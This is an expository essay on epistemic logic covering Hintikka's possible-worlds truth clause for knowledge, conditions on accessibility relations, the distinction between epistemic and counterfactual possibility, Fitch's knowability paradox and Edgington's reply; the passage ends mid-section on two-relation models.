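# Epistemic and counterfactual possibility in the possible-worlds analysis of knowledge

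## Hintikka's definition of knowledge

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge, belief and related notions. Most work in it rests on an idea that the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in the 1960s. Information rules out possibilities, and an agent knows something when it is true in every possibility that the agent cannot rule out. Schwarz's *Epistemic Logic*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, introduces this idea with a murder case. The suspects are the gardener, the butler and the cook, and a credible witness reports that the gardener was out of town. That leaves the butler and the cook, so the investigators still do not know who did it. But if both had keys to the cellar, the investigators now know that the murderer had a key, because this is true in both remaining possibilities.

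Philosophers call such possibilities "possible worlds", and they also use the phrase for ways things might have been. The victim might have gone away that weekend and lived, but no investigator treats this as a way things might actually be, since they all know that the victim is dead. It is a counterfactual possibility, which is something that might have been the case, whether or not anyone knows that it is not. An epistemic possibility is something that may be the case, given what an agent knows. Philosophers disagree about whether the same worlds can serve for both kinds of possibility, and about what determines which worlds an agent can rule out. The definition they disagree about is short and mostly elementary logic.

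### The truth clause

In epistemic logic, a possible world is a complete way for things to be, meaning that it settles every sentence of the language in use as true or false. A world can therefore be small if the language is small. A logician who wants to reason about one fan and one lamp needs worlds that settle the state of each, and can leave out the weather. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) points out that the logician fixes the list of basic sentences at the start, so the model cannot represent a proposition that has yet to occur to the agent.

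Modeling an agent's knowledge requires a set of worlds and an accessibility relation, R. The notation wRv means that an agent in world w cannot rule out being in world v. In that case, v is accessible from w. Which worlds are accessible depends on w, because what an agent can rule out varies from world to world. For example, in a world where a witness watched the gardener board a train, the witness can rule out worlds where the gardener never boarded it. The same witness could not rule them out in a world where they had slept all evening.

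The truth clause for knowledge is then:

> Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every v such that wRv.

Kp means that the agent knows that p. A companion operator, M, has the same clause with "some" in place of "every":

> Mp is true at w if and only if p is true at some v such that wRv.

Mp means that p might be so, for all the agent knows. Logicians call M the dual of K because each can be defined from the other using negation. p is true in some accessible world exactly when it is not the case that p is false in all of them, so Mp is equivalent to ¬K¬p (where ¬ is "not").

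A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a non-empty set W of worlds, a relation R on W, and a valuation V that assigns to each basic sentence the set of worlds where it is true. Together these determine whether each longer sentence is true or false at each world. "Not p" is true where p is false, "p and q" is true where both are true, and the clause above determines where Kp is true. Since the p in that clause may itself contain a K, the model also determines what the agent knows about their own knowledge. At this stage R can be any relation on W.

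### A fan and a lamp

Nora stands in a corridor outside a closed door. The room behind it contains a fan and a lamp. The fan makes a noise that she cannot miss whenever it runs, and she can tell silence from noise. No light gets past the door. Let p be "the fan is running" and q be "the lamp is on". Two basic sentences give four worlds:

- w1: the fan is running and the lamp is on
- w2: the fan is running and the lamp is off
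- w3: the fan is not running and the lamp is on
- w4: the fan is not running and the lamp is off

Suppose that w2 is the actual world. In w2 Nora hears the fan, so she can rule out w3 and w4. She cannot rule out w1, where she would hear the same noise, or w2 itself, so w2Rw1 and w2Rw2. The same reasoning from w1 gives w1Rw1 and w1Rw2. In w3 and w4 she hears nothing, so she can rule out the two noisy worlds but cannot tell the two silent ones apart. Each silent world is therefore accessible from itself and from the other. R contains eight of the sixteen ordered pairs of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, using a clucking hen and a dog that never barks.

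The worlds accessible to Nora from w2 are w1 and w2. Since p is true at both, Kp is true at w2, so she knows that the fan is running. Kq is false at w2 because q is false at w2 itself. K¬q is also false because the lamp is on at w1, so she does not know that the lamp is off, although it is. Mq and M¬q are both true, which formally represents her having no idea whether the lamp is on.

KKp is true at w2 if Kp is true at every world accessible from w2, namely w1 and w2. Kp is true at w2, as just computed. It is also true at w1, because the worlds accessible from w1 are again w1 and w2, and p is true at both. Nora therefore knows that she knows that the fan is running. A similar check shows that K¬Kq is true at w2, so she also knows that she does not know that the lamp is on. She does not know this even at w1, where the lamp is on, because w2, where it is off, is accessible from w1.

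The model represents learning as a loss of accessible worlds. If Nora now opens the door, she can tell all four worlds apart, so the links between w1 and w2 and between w3 and w4 disappear. Each world is then accessible only from itself, and K¬q becomes true at w2.

### Conditions on the accessibility relation

Nora's accessibility relation is tidy because of the way the example was set up, but the truth clause doesn't guarantee this. If we keep the same four worlds but make w4 the only world accessible from w2, then K¬p is true at w2, and Nora "knows" that the fan is not running while it is running. To exclude such models, which don't describe knowledge, it is enough to require that every world be accessible from itself. Then if Kp is true at w, p is true at every world accessible from w, including w itself.

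Other conditions on R match other principles in the same way. A frame consists of W and R without the valuation. A principle is valid on a frame when it is true at every world under every valuation. Each condition below holds of a frame exactly when the principle beside it is valid on that frame.

| Condition on R | Definition | Principle | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | wRw, for every w | T: Kp → p | What an agent knows is true |
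| Symmetric | if wRv, then vRw | B: p → KMp | If p is true, the agent knows that p might be so |
| Transitive | if wRv and vRu, then wRu | 4: Kp → KKp | Whoever knows p knows that they know p (the KK principle) |
| Euclidean | if wRv and wRu, then vRu | 5: ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Whoever does not know p knows that they do not know p |

The proof for transitivity shows the pattern of the others. Suppose R is transitive and Kp is true at w. If v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, then u is accessible from w by transitivity, so p is true at u. Thus p is true at every world accessible from v, and Kp is true at v. The same holds for every v accessible from w, so KKp is true at w. Conversely, suppose R is not transitive, so that for some worlds w, v and u, wRv and vRu but not wRu. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then Kp is true at w. But p is false at u, so Kp is false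 at v, and KKp is false at w.

If p and "if p then q" are both true at every accessible world, then so is q. So whatever R is, anyone who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q. Philosophers call this principle closure. Its extreme consequence is logical omniscience, on which an agent knows everything that follows from what they know, however long the proof. For this reason, Schwarz suggests reading K as *implicit* knowledge, which means that the agent's information settles that p, whether or not the agent has noticed.

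The system S4 adds closure, T and 4 to ordinary logic, and its frames are those where R is reflexive and transitive. S5 adds closure, T and 5, and its frames are those where R is reflexive and Euclidean. A reflexive and Euclidean relation is also symmetric and transitive. (If wRv, then the Euclidean condition applied to wRv and wRw gives vRw, which is symmetry. Transitivity follows similarly.) Such a relation divides the worlds into separate cells, like Nora's noisy pair and silent pair, and within a cell every world is accessible from every other.

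S5 attributes a great deal of self-knowledge to the agent. In *Where's the Bridge?*, an article on the relation between epistemic logic and the general theory of knowledge, Hendricks and Symons (2006) point out that S5 has the following theorem: if p is false, the agent knows that they do not know p. By T, the agent does not know p if p is false, and by principle 5, they know that they do not know it. So an agent in an S5 model never mistakes a false belief for knowledge, whereas an agent in an S4 model can.

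### What Hintikka wrote in 1962, 1969 and 2007

Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) contains the idea behind the truth clause, but formalizes it with sets of sentences, which Hintikka called model sets. Modern presentations tend to attribute the whole clause to the book, including possible worlds. Rod Girle's chapter *The possible worlds of knowledge* (2003) states that the book made no explicit use of possible worlds as such, although the phrase does occur in an informal explanation discussed below. The Finnish philosopher G.H. von Wright had begun the formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Hintikka's model sets gave the symbols an interpretation, which earlier systems of axioms lacked.

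A model set is a set of sentences that obeys certain rules, which Arló-Costa lists in a review of *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*. If a sentence is in the set, its negation is not. If "A and B" is in the set, so are A and B. If "A or B" is in the set, so is at least one of A and B. A model set need not contain either a given sentence or its negation, whereas a possible world makes every sentence true or false. For example, the set whose only member is "the fan is running" is a model set, even though it doesn't specify whether the lamp is on.

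Two further rules cover knowledge. Hintikka labelled them (C.K) and (C.KK*), and they refer to a relation of "alternativeness" between model sets, the ancestor of R:

- (C.K): if "a knows that p" is in a model set, then p is in it too.
- (C.KK*): if "a knows that p" is in a model set, then "a knows that p" is also in every alternative to that set with respect to a.

(C.K) makes knowledge imply truth. Together the two rules yield the familiar half of the truth clause, because if the agent knows p, then "a knows that p" is in every alternative, and therefore so is p. They also require the knowledge itself, not only p, to carry over to every alternative.

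The book also uses "defensible" in place of "consistent". Suppose Nora knows that the fan is running and that if the fan is running the power is on, but has not put the two together and does not know that the power is on. This is a common lapse, and a description of it contains no contradiction, but Hintikka calls such a description "indefensible". According to *Some Reflections on Quantified Epistemic Logic* (1972), a sentence is defensible when it is true in at least one of what Hintikka called the "most knowledgeable of possible worlds", where everyone who knows or believes anything also knows or believes all that follows from it. A sentence is "self-sustaining" when its negation is indefensible, and this notion takes the place of validity. The laws of the 1962 system therefore hold for people who have drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, and were never meant to describe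 how people actually reason.

The formulation in terms of worlds comes from Hintikka's 1969 paper "Semantics for Propositional Attitudes". A propositional attitude is a state such as knowing, believing or hoping that something is so. According to Hintikka, attributing any such attitude involves "a division of all possible worlds" into those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it (quoted in Rendsvig, Symons and Wang 2023, *Notes to Epistemic Logic*). He called this slightly oversimplified and added in brackets that the worlds in question are those we can distinguish in the part of the language we are using, which makes them much more like Nora's four worlds than like whole universes.

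Hintikka kept this division for nearly forty years but changed the vocabulary. In 2003 he called philosophers' talk of possible worlds "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" and proposed "scenarios" instead. In 2007 he again described knowledge as a dichotomy between the scenarios compatible with what one knows and those incompatible with it, and said this was enough for most of epistemic logic. Jago (2006) treats the model sets of 1962 and the later scenarios as the same thing, possibilities with a logical structure, so that a conjunction holds in one only if both its parts do. That is fair for most purposes, but the fact that they need not be complete matters when choosing a logic.

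Hintikka chose S4. Condition (C.K) gives reflexivity and (C.KK*) gives transitivity, but Hintikka explicitly rejected symmetry, which S5 requires. The case for transitivity depends on what counts as "compatible with what the agent knows". In one state of affairs, the fan is running but Nora has gone deaf and doesn't know that it is. Everything she now knows about the fan is true there, but (C.KK*) excludes this state from the alternatives because she doesn't *know* it there. Hintikka's notion of knowledge was demanding. Hendricks and Symons quote the book as saying that someone who claims to know p in the strong sense implicitly denies that further information would have changed their view. If knowledge carries that commitment, Nora's knowledge already excludes any situation in which she would withdraw her claim. Anyone who thinks ordinary knowledge is less secure than this has less reason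 to accept the rule.

The argument against symmetry, which Arló-Costa quotes from page 37 of the book, is that nothing I know excludes my knowing more than I do. Suppose that in one model set Nora knows that the fan is running and, for all she knows, the lamp is on. In another, she also knows that the fan is running, but she knows that the lamp is off. The second set is an alternative to the first because it preserves everything she knows in the first. The first is not an alternative to the second, because (C.KK*) requires her to know that the lamp is off in every alternative to the second, and in the first she does not know this.

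Yet the four-world model above made R symmetric without any problem, because in that model Nora knows how ignorant she is. At w2 she knows that she does not know the lamp to be off, so she can rule out any world in which she does know it. Arló-Costa observes that Hintikka's argument fits partial states of affairs better than complete worlds, and the example supports this. A partial description can omit whether Nora knows the extent of her ignorance, but a complete world has to settle the matter, and the argument does not apply if she does know it.

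### The circularity objection

As a definition of knowledge, the truth clause is circular and can't explain knowledge to someone who doesn't already know what it is, because the accessible worlds are those compatible with what the agent knows. The circularity is explicit in the lecture slides that accompany Schwarz's *Logic 2*, where S knows that P if and only if "P is true at all worlds compatible with S's knowledge".

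Replacing "knows" with "information" does not help much. The 2019 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explained the clause informally by worlds "compatible with what a knows at w". Since its 2023 revision, the entry has used "compatible with the information a has at w". This sounds less circular, but it requires an account of what it is to have information. If misinformation counts, the agent will "know" falsehoods. If only true information counts, and only when the agent has acquired it in the right way, we are back to asking what knowledge is. Hendricks and Symons make a similar complaint about philosophers who prefer information to knowledge because it seems less troublesome. They think the same traditional problems afflict both.

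The better reply is that the clause fixes how K behaves once R is given, and was never a definition of that kind. Its right-hand side refers to R but not to knowledge, and in a Kripke model R can be any relation. Arló-Costa defends this approach with a comparison from a book on causation by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Philosophers since Plato have tried to define their notions, while mathematicians since Euclid have written down axioms that use a notion without defining it and worked out the consequences. The second method has the better record, which includes Euclid's geometry, Newton's physics and Kolmogorov's theory of probability.

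Even on the circular reading of R, the clause has substantial content. On this reading, v is accessible from w when everything the agent knows at w is true at v. Half of the clause is then trivial: if the agent knows p, p is true at every accessible world by definition. The other half is that if p is true at every accessible world, the agent knows p. This means that the agent knows whatever follows from what they know, which many philosophers deny.

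The truth clause gives a structure but leaves R unspecified, and R has to supply everything that distinguishes knowing from not knowing in a particular case. If a proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, then R and the clause together determine which propositions the agent knows at each world. The reverse also holds. If we have a complete list of what the agent knows at w, and this knowledge obeys the clause for some unknown R, we can work out which worlds are accessible from w. One proposition on the list is true at exactly the accessible worlds, since the clause makes that proposition known. Any world where everything on the list is true must therefore be accessible. Conversely, the clause ensures that everything on the list is true at every accessible world. The accessible worlds are therefore exactly those where the whole list is true. Since this holds for every w, R and the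 facts about knowledge determine each other, and nobody can specify R without taking a position on what the agent knows.

Hintikka accepted this. In a 2007 passage that Hendricks quotes in a review of *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka wrote that the totality of scenarios incompatible with a person's knowledge determines what that person knows "and vice versa". A scenario is incompatible with someone's knowledge when they are "entitled" to disregard it, and Hintikka did not think that logic could provide the entitlement. Hendricks and Symons, crediting Hintikka, hold that the problem of which scenarios one may legitimately exclude is equivalent to the problem of defining knowledge. In *Epistemology without Knowledge and without Belief*, the opening chapter of *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka asks whether the large literature on defining knowledge is on target at all, and makes clear that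 he finds most current work in the theory of knowledge unproductive and out of date.

That literature began at almost the same time as epistemic logic. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases of justified true belief that fall short of knowledge, refuting the definition that most philosophers had relied on. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, remarks on the coincidence with Hintikka's book and on the large amount of work that Gettier's paper prompted. The two projects fit together because Gettier's successors were trying to work out which possibilities of error a knower has to exclude, which the truth clause does not specify.

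Whether Nora knows that the fan is running depends on which worlds are accessible. Suppose we add a fifth world, w5, in which the fan is off and a loudspeaker behind the door is playing a recording of it. If w5 is accessible from w2, where the fan is running and there is no loudspeaker, then Kp is false at w2 and Nora does not know that the fan is running. If w5 is not accessible, she may know it. The truth clause does not settle whether w5 is accessible. Hendricks and Symons point out that logical consistency is too weak a test of accessibility, because it lets in worlds where an evil deceiver controls all our experience, and then hardly anyone knows anything about the world around them.

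Philosophers who judge by what Nora can hear will count w5 as accessible, because it sounds just like w2. Others will ask whether somebody could easily have put a loudspeaker there, or whether anyone in the conversation has given a reason to take loudspeakers seriously. Hendricks and Symons find all these tests in existing theories. Alvin Goldman's theory uses sameness of perception, Fred Dretske's and Robert Nozick's use closeness to the actual world, and David Lewis's uses conversational context. These philosophers mostly call possibilities "relevant" where logicians call them "accessible", and Hendricks and Symons see no difference in principle between the two.

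## What might be the case and what might have been the case

Tests of accessibility try to settle which ways things may in fact be. English also lets us talk about ways things might have been instead, and it uses much the same vocabulary for both. Compare:

> Japan may have won the Second World War.

> Japan might have won the Second World War.

The first is wrong for anyone who knows how the war ended, because that knowledge rules out a Japanese victory. The second concerns other courses the war could have taken, so Japan's defeat does not refute it.

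Conditionals divide in the same way. Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept the indicative conditional "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did." But that knowledge gives almost no reason to accept the counterfactual conditional "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." For that to be true, there would need to have been something like a second gunman waiting in case the first failed.

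The wording doesn't always settle which kind of possibility a speaker means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example "Aristotle might not have been a philosopher", which can mean that Aristotle could have taken up another career or that the evidence leaves open whether he ever did any philosophy. A better test is whether the answer can differ from one person to another. If my cousin has heard that our grandmother cancelled her trip to Venezuela and I haven't, I can truly say "perhaps she's in Venezuela" and my cousin can't. But whether she could have gone has the same answer for both of us.

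### Neither kind contains the other

Philosophers mostly study ways things might have been in the broadest sense, which they call metaphysical possibility. Everyday uses of "could have" are narrower. In the everyday sense, a prisoner in chains could not have run away, but in the metaphysical sense the prisoner could have, since nobody had to put the chains on.

A Japanese victory is metaphysically possible but epistemically impossible. The same is true of the negation of any known fact that could have been otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the more extreme example of Descartes, who could have failed to exist, although what he knew ruled that out.

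Mathematics supplies examples of the reverse, in which something is epistemically possible but could not have been the case. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, mathematicians could not rule out a counterexample, so it was epistemically possible for them that the theorem was false. On the usual view, however, mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so a counterexample was impossible all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone with neither a proof nor a counterexample will want to say that the conjecture is possibly true and also possibly false. These claims are consistent if they are about what the speaker can rule out,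 but if they were about mathematical possibility, they would make the conjecture both necessarily true and necessarily false.

### Necessary truths that we learn by observation

Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that astronomy, as well as mathematics and logic, produces such cases. Early Greek observers called a bright body in the evening sky "Hesperus" and one in the morning sky "Phosphorus", and took them to be different, but both are Venus. According to Kripke, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a necessary truth, although it took observation to discover it.

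*Kripke on the necessary a posteriori I* sets out the argument for necessity, which has two premises. The first is that every object is necessarily identical to itself. The second is Leibniz's law: if x and y are the same object, whatever is true of x is true of y.

1. Suppose that x = y.
2. Necessarily, x = x. So it is true of x that it is necessarily identical to x.
3. By Leibniz's law, this is also true of y. So necessarily, x = y.

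Kripke argues informally for the necessity of identity by asking which pair of objects could be a counterexample. A pair of distinct objects can't be a counterexample, because they aren't identical, and neither can an object paired with itself, because nothing could have been distinct from itself.

This argument is about objects, so it needs a further claim about names to show that the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessarily true. The phrase "the inventor of bifocals" refers to Benjamin Franklin, but somebody else might have invented them, so "Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is true without being necessary. Kripke holds that names, unlike this phrase, refer to the same object in every possibility we describe, and philosophers call such expressions rigid designators. We still use "Hesperus" to talk about Venus, for example, when we describe a course of events in which Venus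 is never visible in the evening. Someone who thinks that "Hesperus" is short for "the bright body visible in the evening" can accept all three steps above and still say that the sentence might have been false.

The other half of Kripke's view is that nobody could have found out that Hesperus is Phosphorus by reflection alone. In support, Kripke points out that people could have had exactly the evidence that the early observers had, and used the same two names, while looking at two different planets. That isn't a case of Venus being distinct from itself. It is a case in which the *names* refer to different things, which explains why the identity seems as though it might have failed. (Some philosophers go further and evaluate a single sentence at a world in two ways, as a hypothesis about where we live or as an alternative to it.)

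Logical possibility, or freedom from contradiction under the rules of logic, differs from both epistemic and counterfactual possibility. "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" has the form "a is not b", which contradicts no rule of logic. The denial of Fermat's theorem conflicts with the axioms of mathematics, but not with the rules of logic alone, because they don't constrain what a plus sign means. The denial of a theorem of pure logic that nobody has yet proved is a contradiction, but people who have not found the proof seem unable to rule it out.

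| Sentence | Epistemically possible? | Metaphysically possible? | Logically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | Yes, for Nora in the corridor | Yes | Yes |
| Japan won the Second World War | No, for anyone who knows how it ended | Yes | Yes |
| Fermat's last theorem is false | Yes, for mathematicians before the proof | No | Yes, by the rules of logic alone |
| Hesperus is not Phosphorus | Yes, for the early observers | No | Yes |
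| The denial of an unproved theorem of logic | Apparently yes | No | No |

The last row includes "apparently" because of logical omniscience. If every world obeys the rules of logic, the agent already knows every theorem.

### The fan and the lamp again

The four-world model of Nora's corridor can represent both kinds of possibility at once. Suppose that each of the four worlds is a way things might have been, and add an operator □ for metaphysical necessity, with ◇ as its dual:

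> □p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world in W.

> ◇p is true at w if and only if p is true at some world in W.

These clauses don't mention R. In w2, where the fan is running and the lamp is off, Nora can rule out the two silent worlds. With p for "the fan is running", we get:

- Kp is true at w2, as before, because p is true at w1 and w2.
- □p is false at w2, because p is false at w3 and w4.
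- ◇¬p is true at w2, because of those same silent worlds.
- M¬p is false at w2, because neither silent world is accessible.

So Nora knows that the fan is running, although it might not have been. She also knows that it might not have been, since ◇¬p is true at both w1 and w2. These two pieces of knowledge are consistent because the worlds that make ◇¬p true are ones she has ruled out as descriptions of her situation.

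Let q be "the lamp is on". At w2, Mq and ◇q are both true, and w1 is enough to make each true. When Nora opens the door and sees that the lamp is off, w1 stops being epistemically accessible and Mq becomes false. ◇q stays true because her observation doesn't change what might have been the case.

The model has a serious defect, though, because it implies that Nora knows every necessary truth. Every accessible world is in W, so if p is true throughout W, it is true at every accessible world, and □p therefore implies Kp. If we add names of planets to the language and interpret them at these four worlds as Kripke does, Nora knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus without ever having looked at the sky. The same kind of model implies that mathematicians in 1700 knew Fermat's Last Theorem. To avoid this result, we need either worlds that aren't ways things might have been or some other way of evaluating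 sentences at the worlds we have.

### Metaphysical necessity from counterfactuals

The clause for □ presupposes that we know which worlds are ways things might have been. Williamson (2007), in *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, connects metaphysical necessity to the more familiar counterfactual conditionals. If you see a rock slide down a mountain into a bush, you might judge that it would have rolled on into a lake if nothing had stopped it. You reach this judgment by imagining the slope without the bush, guided by your sense of how rocks fall. Williamson thinks that we often gain knowledge this way, and that anyone who can handle such conditionals can already handle metaphysical necessity.

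Write A > B for "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". Williamson relies on two principles:

> Necessity: if □(A → B), then A > B.

> Possibility: if A > B, then if A is possible, B is possible.

Now let ⊥ be a contradiction. If A is necessary, then so is ¬A → ⊥, because the two are logically equivalent. The first principle then gives ¬A > ⊥. Conversely, suppose that ¬A > ⊥. By the second principle, if ¬A is possible, so is a contradiction. Contradictions aren't possible, so neither is ¬A, which means that A is necessary. Hence:

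> □A if and only if ¬A > ⊥.

Something is necessary if supposing it false would lead to a contradiction. David Lewis defined necessity this way in 1973. Robert Stalnaker had used a close variant in 1968, on which a truth is necessary if its own negation counterfactually implies it. Lewis and Stalnaker both seem to have regarded their definitions mainly as convenient abbreviations. Williamson also gives a version that doesn't mention contradiction, on which A is necessary if A would still have been the case whatever had been the case.

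Supposing that Nora's fan had been off leads to no contradiction, so its running was not necessary. Supposing that gold had not been the element with atomic number 79 does lead to a contradiction, if we know enough chemistry. Our knowledge of the atomic number isn't enough to explain this difference, because we also know that the fan is running and can easily set that aside. According to Williamson, counterfactual thinking requires us to hold fixed what a substance is made of, but not whether a fan is on.

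The definition makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause true. This looks wrong in some cases. Someone who answered "11" to "What is 5 + 7?" but thinks they answered "13" might say, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right". Daniel Nolan and others regard conditionals like this as false. Williamson replies that such intuitions fail once we work out what the supposition implies. If 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. Then someone with no right answers would have one right answer. This reply is effective against the arithmetical example, but not everyone will trust a long deduction over a fairly firm judgment about what a sentence means.

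A separate problem is that some counterfactuals are about what the speaker knows. Vetter's *Williamsonian Modal Epistemology, Possibility-Based* repeats an example from Bas van Fraassen. A conjuror holds up a penny and claims to have taken it from a boy's pocket. The boy objects that all the coins in his pocket are silver, so if that coin had come from his pocket, it would have been silver. He is reasoning from what he knows about his coins, not claiming that his pocket would have transformed the penny.

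The definition fails on readings like the boy's. The simplest epistemic reading of A > B is that B is true at every accessible world where A is true, or K(A → B). Putting ¬A and ⊥ in place of A and B gives K(¬A → ⊥), which is equivalent to KA, so the definition would equate necessity with knowledge. It would be "necessary" at w2 that the fan is running, because Nora can hear it. And "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would not have been necessary for the early observers, who could suppose it false without contradicting anything they knew. Real epistemic counterfactuals are more complicated, since speakers often set aside part of what they know, as the boy sets aside his certainty that the penny was never in his pocket. But the early observers would still not have reached a contradiction by setting knowledge aside.

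Vetter doubts that speakers reliably tell the two readings apart. In a large study of English texts, the linguist Peter Collins classified 64.3% of hypothetical uses of "would" as epistemic, and only 22.9% as being about what circumstances allow. Vetter thinks linguists sometimes classify too many uses as epistemic, but takes the disagreement as evidence that the distinction isn't obvious. She prefers to begin with "can", which is much less ambiguous. "Every radio may get Chicago stations and no radio may get Chicago stations" has a consistent reading, on which the speaker has no idea what the radios receive. With "can" in place of "may", the sentence is contradictory.

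Vetter's worry is about how people first acquire the idea of metaphysical necessity. It doesn't affect the derivation, since a logician can stipulate that > is not epistemic. But anyone who follows that stipulation must already have some grasp of the difference between what might be and what might have been, so that grasp can't come from the definition.

### If every truth could be known

Mixing the two kinds of possibility has surprising consequences. Many philosophers have held that every truth is one that somebody could, at least in principle, come to know. Verificationists of the early twentieth century were committed to something like it, and so are later antirealists such as Michael Dummett, who explain truth in terms of what we can verify. The claim combines ◇ with K:

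> Knowability: for every p, if p then ◇Kp.

In this principle, K usually means that someone knows p at some time. A short argument shows that the principle entails an absurd and seemingly far stronger claim, that every truth is known by someone at some time. Alonzo Church found the argument and passed it to Frederic Fitch in 1945 as the anonymous referee of a paper. Fitch published it in 1963 in an article about the concept of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), researchers did not identify Church as the referee until 2005.

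Suppose for contradiction that p is a truth that nobody ever knows.

1. p ∧ ¬Kp. (This is the supposition, with ∧ for "and".)
2. So ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp), by Knowability.
3. Suppose now that K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both parts, so Kp and K¬Kp.
4. What people know is true, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give both Kp and ¬Kp. So K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is false.
6. The proof in steps 3 to 5 used only general principles about knowledge, so its result holds in every way things might have been: ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
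7. This contradicts step 2. So there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

To see the problem in the example of Nora's lamp, suppose we add four worlds, o1 to o4, which match w1 to w4 except that the door is open and Nora can see the lamp. Each new world is accessible only from itself, and the original worlds keep their old links. Let K again stand for Nora's knowledge, and let w1 be the actual world, so the lamp is on and Nora doesn't know it. "The lamp is on" is a truth that she could have known, because she knows it at o1. "The lamp is on and Nora doesn't know it" is also true at w1, but there is no world where she knows both parts of it, since at w1 she doesn't know the first part, and at o1 she does, which makes the second part false.

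The premises about knowledge are hard to give up, since versions of the argument work without assuming that knowing a conjunction requires knowing its parts. One option is to weaken the logic. In intuitionistic logic, which doesn't allow us to infer p from ¬¬p, the argument shows that there are no unknown truths, but we can't conclude that if p is true, someone knows p. Ruling out unknown truths is still uncomfortable, since it implies that if nobody ever knows p, p is false. Neil Tennant instead restricts Knowability to statements that someone can know without contradiction. Critics object that the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong.

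### Edgington's reply

Dorothy Edgington, who elsewhere treats epistemic and metaphysical modality as two separate families, proposed a different revision in 1985. When ◇ takes us from w1 to another world, "Nora doesn't know it" starts to concern her ignorance in that other world. The truth we began with was about her ignorance in w1. Edgington's version of the principle keeps it that way:

> If actually p, then ◇K(actually p).

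Here "actually" always refers back to the actual situation, even when we are considering what someone knows in another situation. This removes the contradiction. Somebody in another situation can know both that p is actually true and that actually nobody knows it, because the knowledge is in that situation and the ignorance is in the actual one. Edgington prefers situations to worlds because a thinker can leave out irrelevant detail and needn't describe a whole universe.

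*Counterfactual knowability revisited* (Schlöder 2019) develops an example of Edgington's in which scientists have one chance to land a probe on a disintegrating comet. Suppose the probe breaks on landing, so nobody ever learns what the comet was made of. If the landing had succeeded, the scientists would have known the comet's composition. They would also have known that if the probe had broken, the comet would have had the same composition and nobody would have found out. Similarly, at o1 Nora can see the lamp and can know that if she had left the door shut, the lamp would have been on without her knowing.

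The main objection, from Williamson, is that someone in a non-actual situation has no way to pick out the actual one. If Nora says "actually" at o1, the word refers to o1, so she has to use a description, α, instead. She then knows about the actual situation only in the form of a conditional, "if α had been the case, the lamp would have been on". As Schlöder reconstructs the objection, α must single out the actual situation no matter where we start from. The lamp is on in the actual situation, so the nearest situation that fits α will always be one where the lamp is on. The conditional is then equivalent to "if α had been the case and the lamp had been on, the lamp would have been on", which is a logical truth that Nora could know without opening the door.

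A looser description avoids the triviality but doesn't by itself identify the actual world. Suppose that α is just "the door is shut". From o1, the nearest world with the door shut is w1, where the lamp is on, and from o2 it is w2, where the lamp is off. Nora therefore learns something substantial when she learns that the lamp would have been on, but her description fits all four of the original worlds.

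Edgington (2010), in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth*, answers that non-trivial knowledge of this kind is possible, and gives sufficient conditions for it. She thinks philosophers exaggerate how isolated counterfactual situations are from ours. The scientists whose probe lands safely share a history with us up to the landing, and can refer to our situation as the one in which the landing went wrong. Schlöder objects that this works best when there are only two outcomes. A roll of two dice has 36, so "the other outcome" doesn't identify any of them, and the thinker again needs a description and faces the same dilemma.

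Schlöder's own solution is to drop the requirement that α single out the actual situation from every world. α only has to do so from worlds that differ from the actual one because someone has successfully carried out an inquiry. If w1 is actual, o1 is such a world, since the relevant difference is that Nora opened the door. At o2 the lamp is off, so what Nora learns there about shut doors doesn't count as knowledge of w1.

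How much this matters depends on what the principle is for. Schlöder notes that Edgington wasn't trying to defend a theory of truth. The comet example is enough to show that people could have known some truths that nobody will ever know, including the truth that nobody will ever know them. But an antirealist needs the principle to hold for every truth. Williamson (1987) argues in *On knowledge of the unknowable* that Edgington's account of cases like the comet doesn't extend to every truth, even setting aside the problem of picking out the actual situation.

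## The view that one set of worlds serves both kinds of possibility

An obvious way to avoid implying that Nora knows every necessary truth is to add more worlds to the model and give each kind of possibility its own accessibility relation. A world where Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets could then be epistemically possible for someone who knows no astronomy, even though it is not counterfactually possible.

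This repair is easiest to test on a priori truths, which someone could know by reasoning alone, rather than on what particular people know. On the two-relation view, a sentence is a priori if it is true at every world that reasoning alone cannot rule out.

### Why two accessibility relations are not enough

Schwarz uses the example of Jack the Ripper, the name for whoever committed a series of murders in London in 1888. We don't need any evidence to reject the suggestion that Jack the Ripper had nothing to do with those murders, so it is a priori that Jack the Ripper was guilty. But it isn't necessary, since the person who committed the murders could have led a blameless life.

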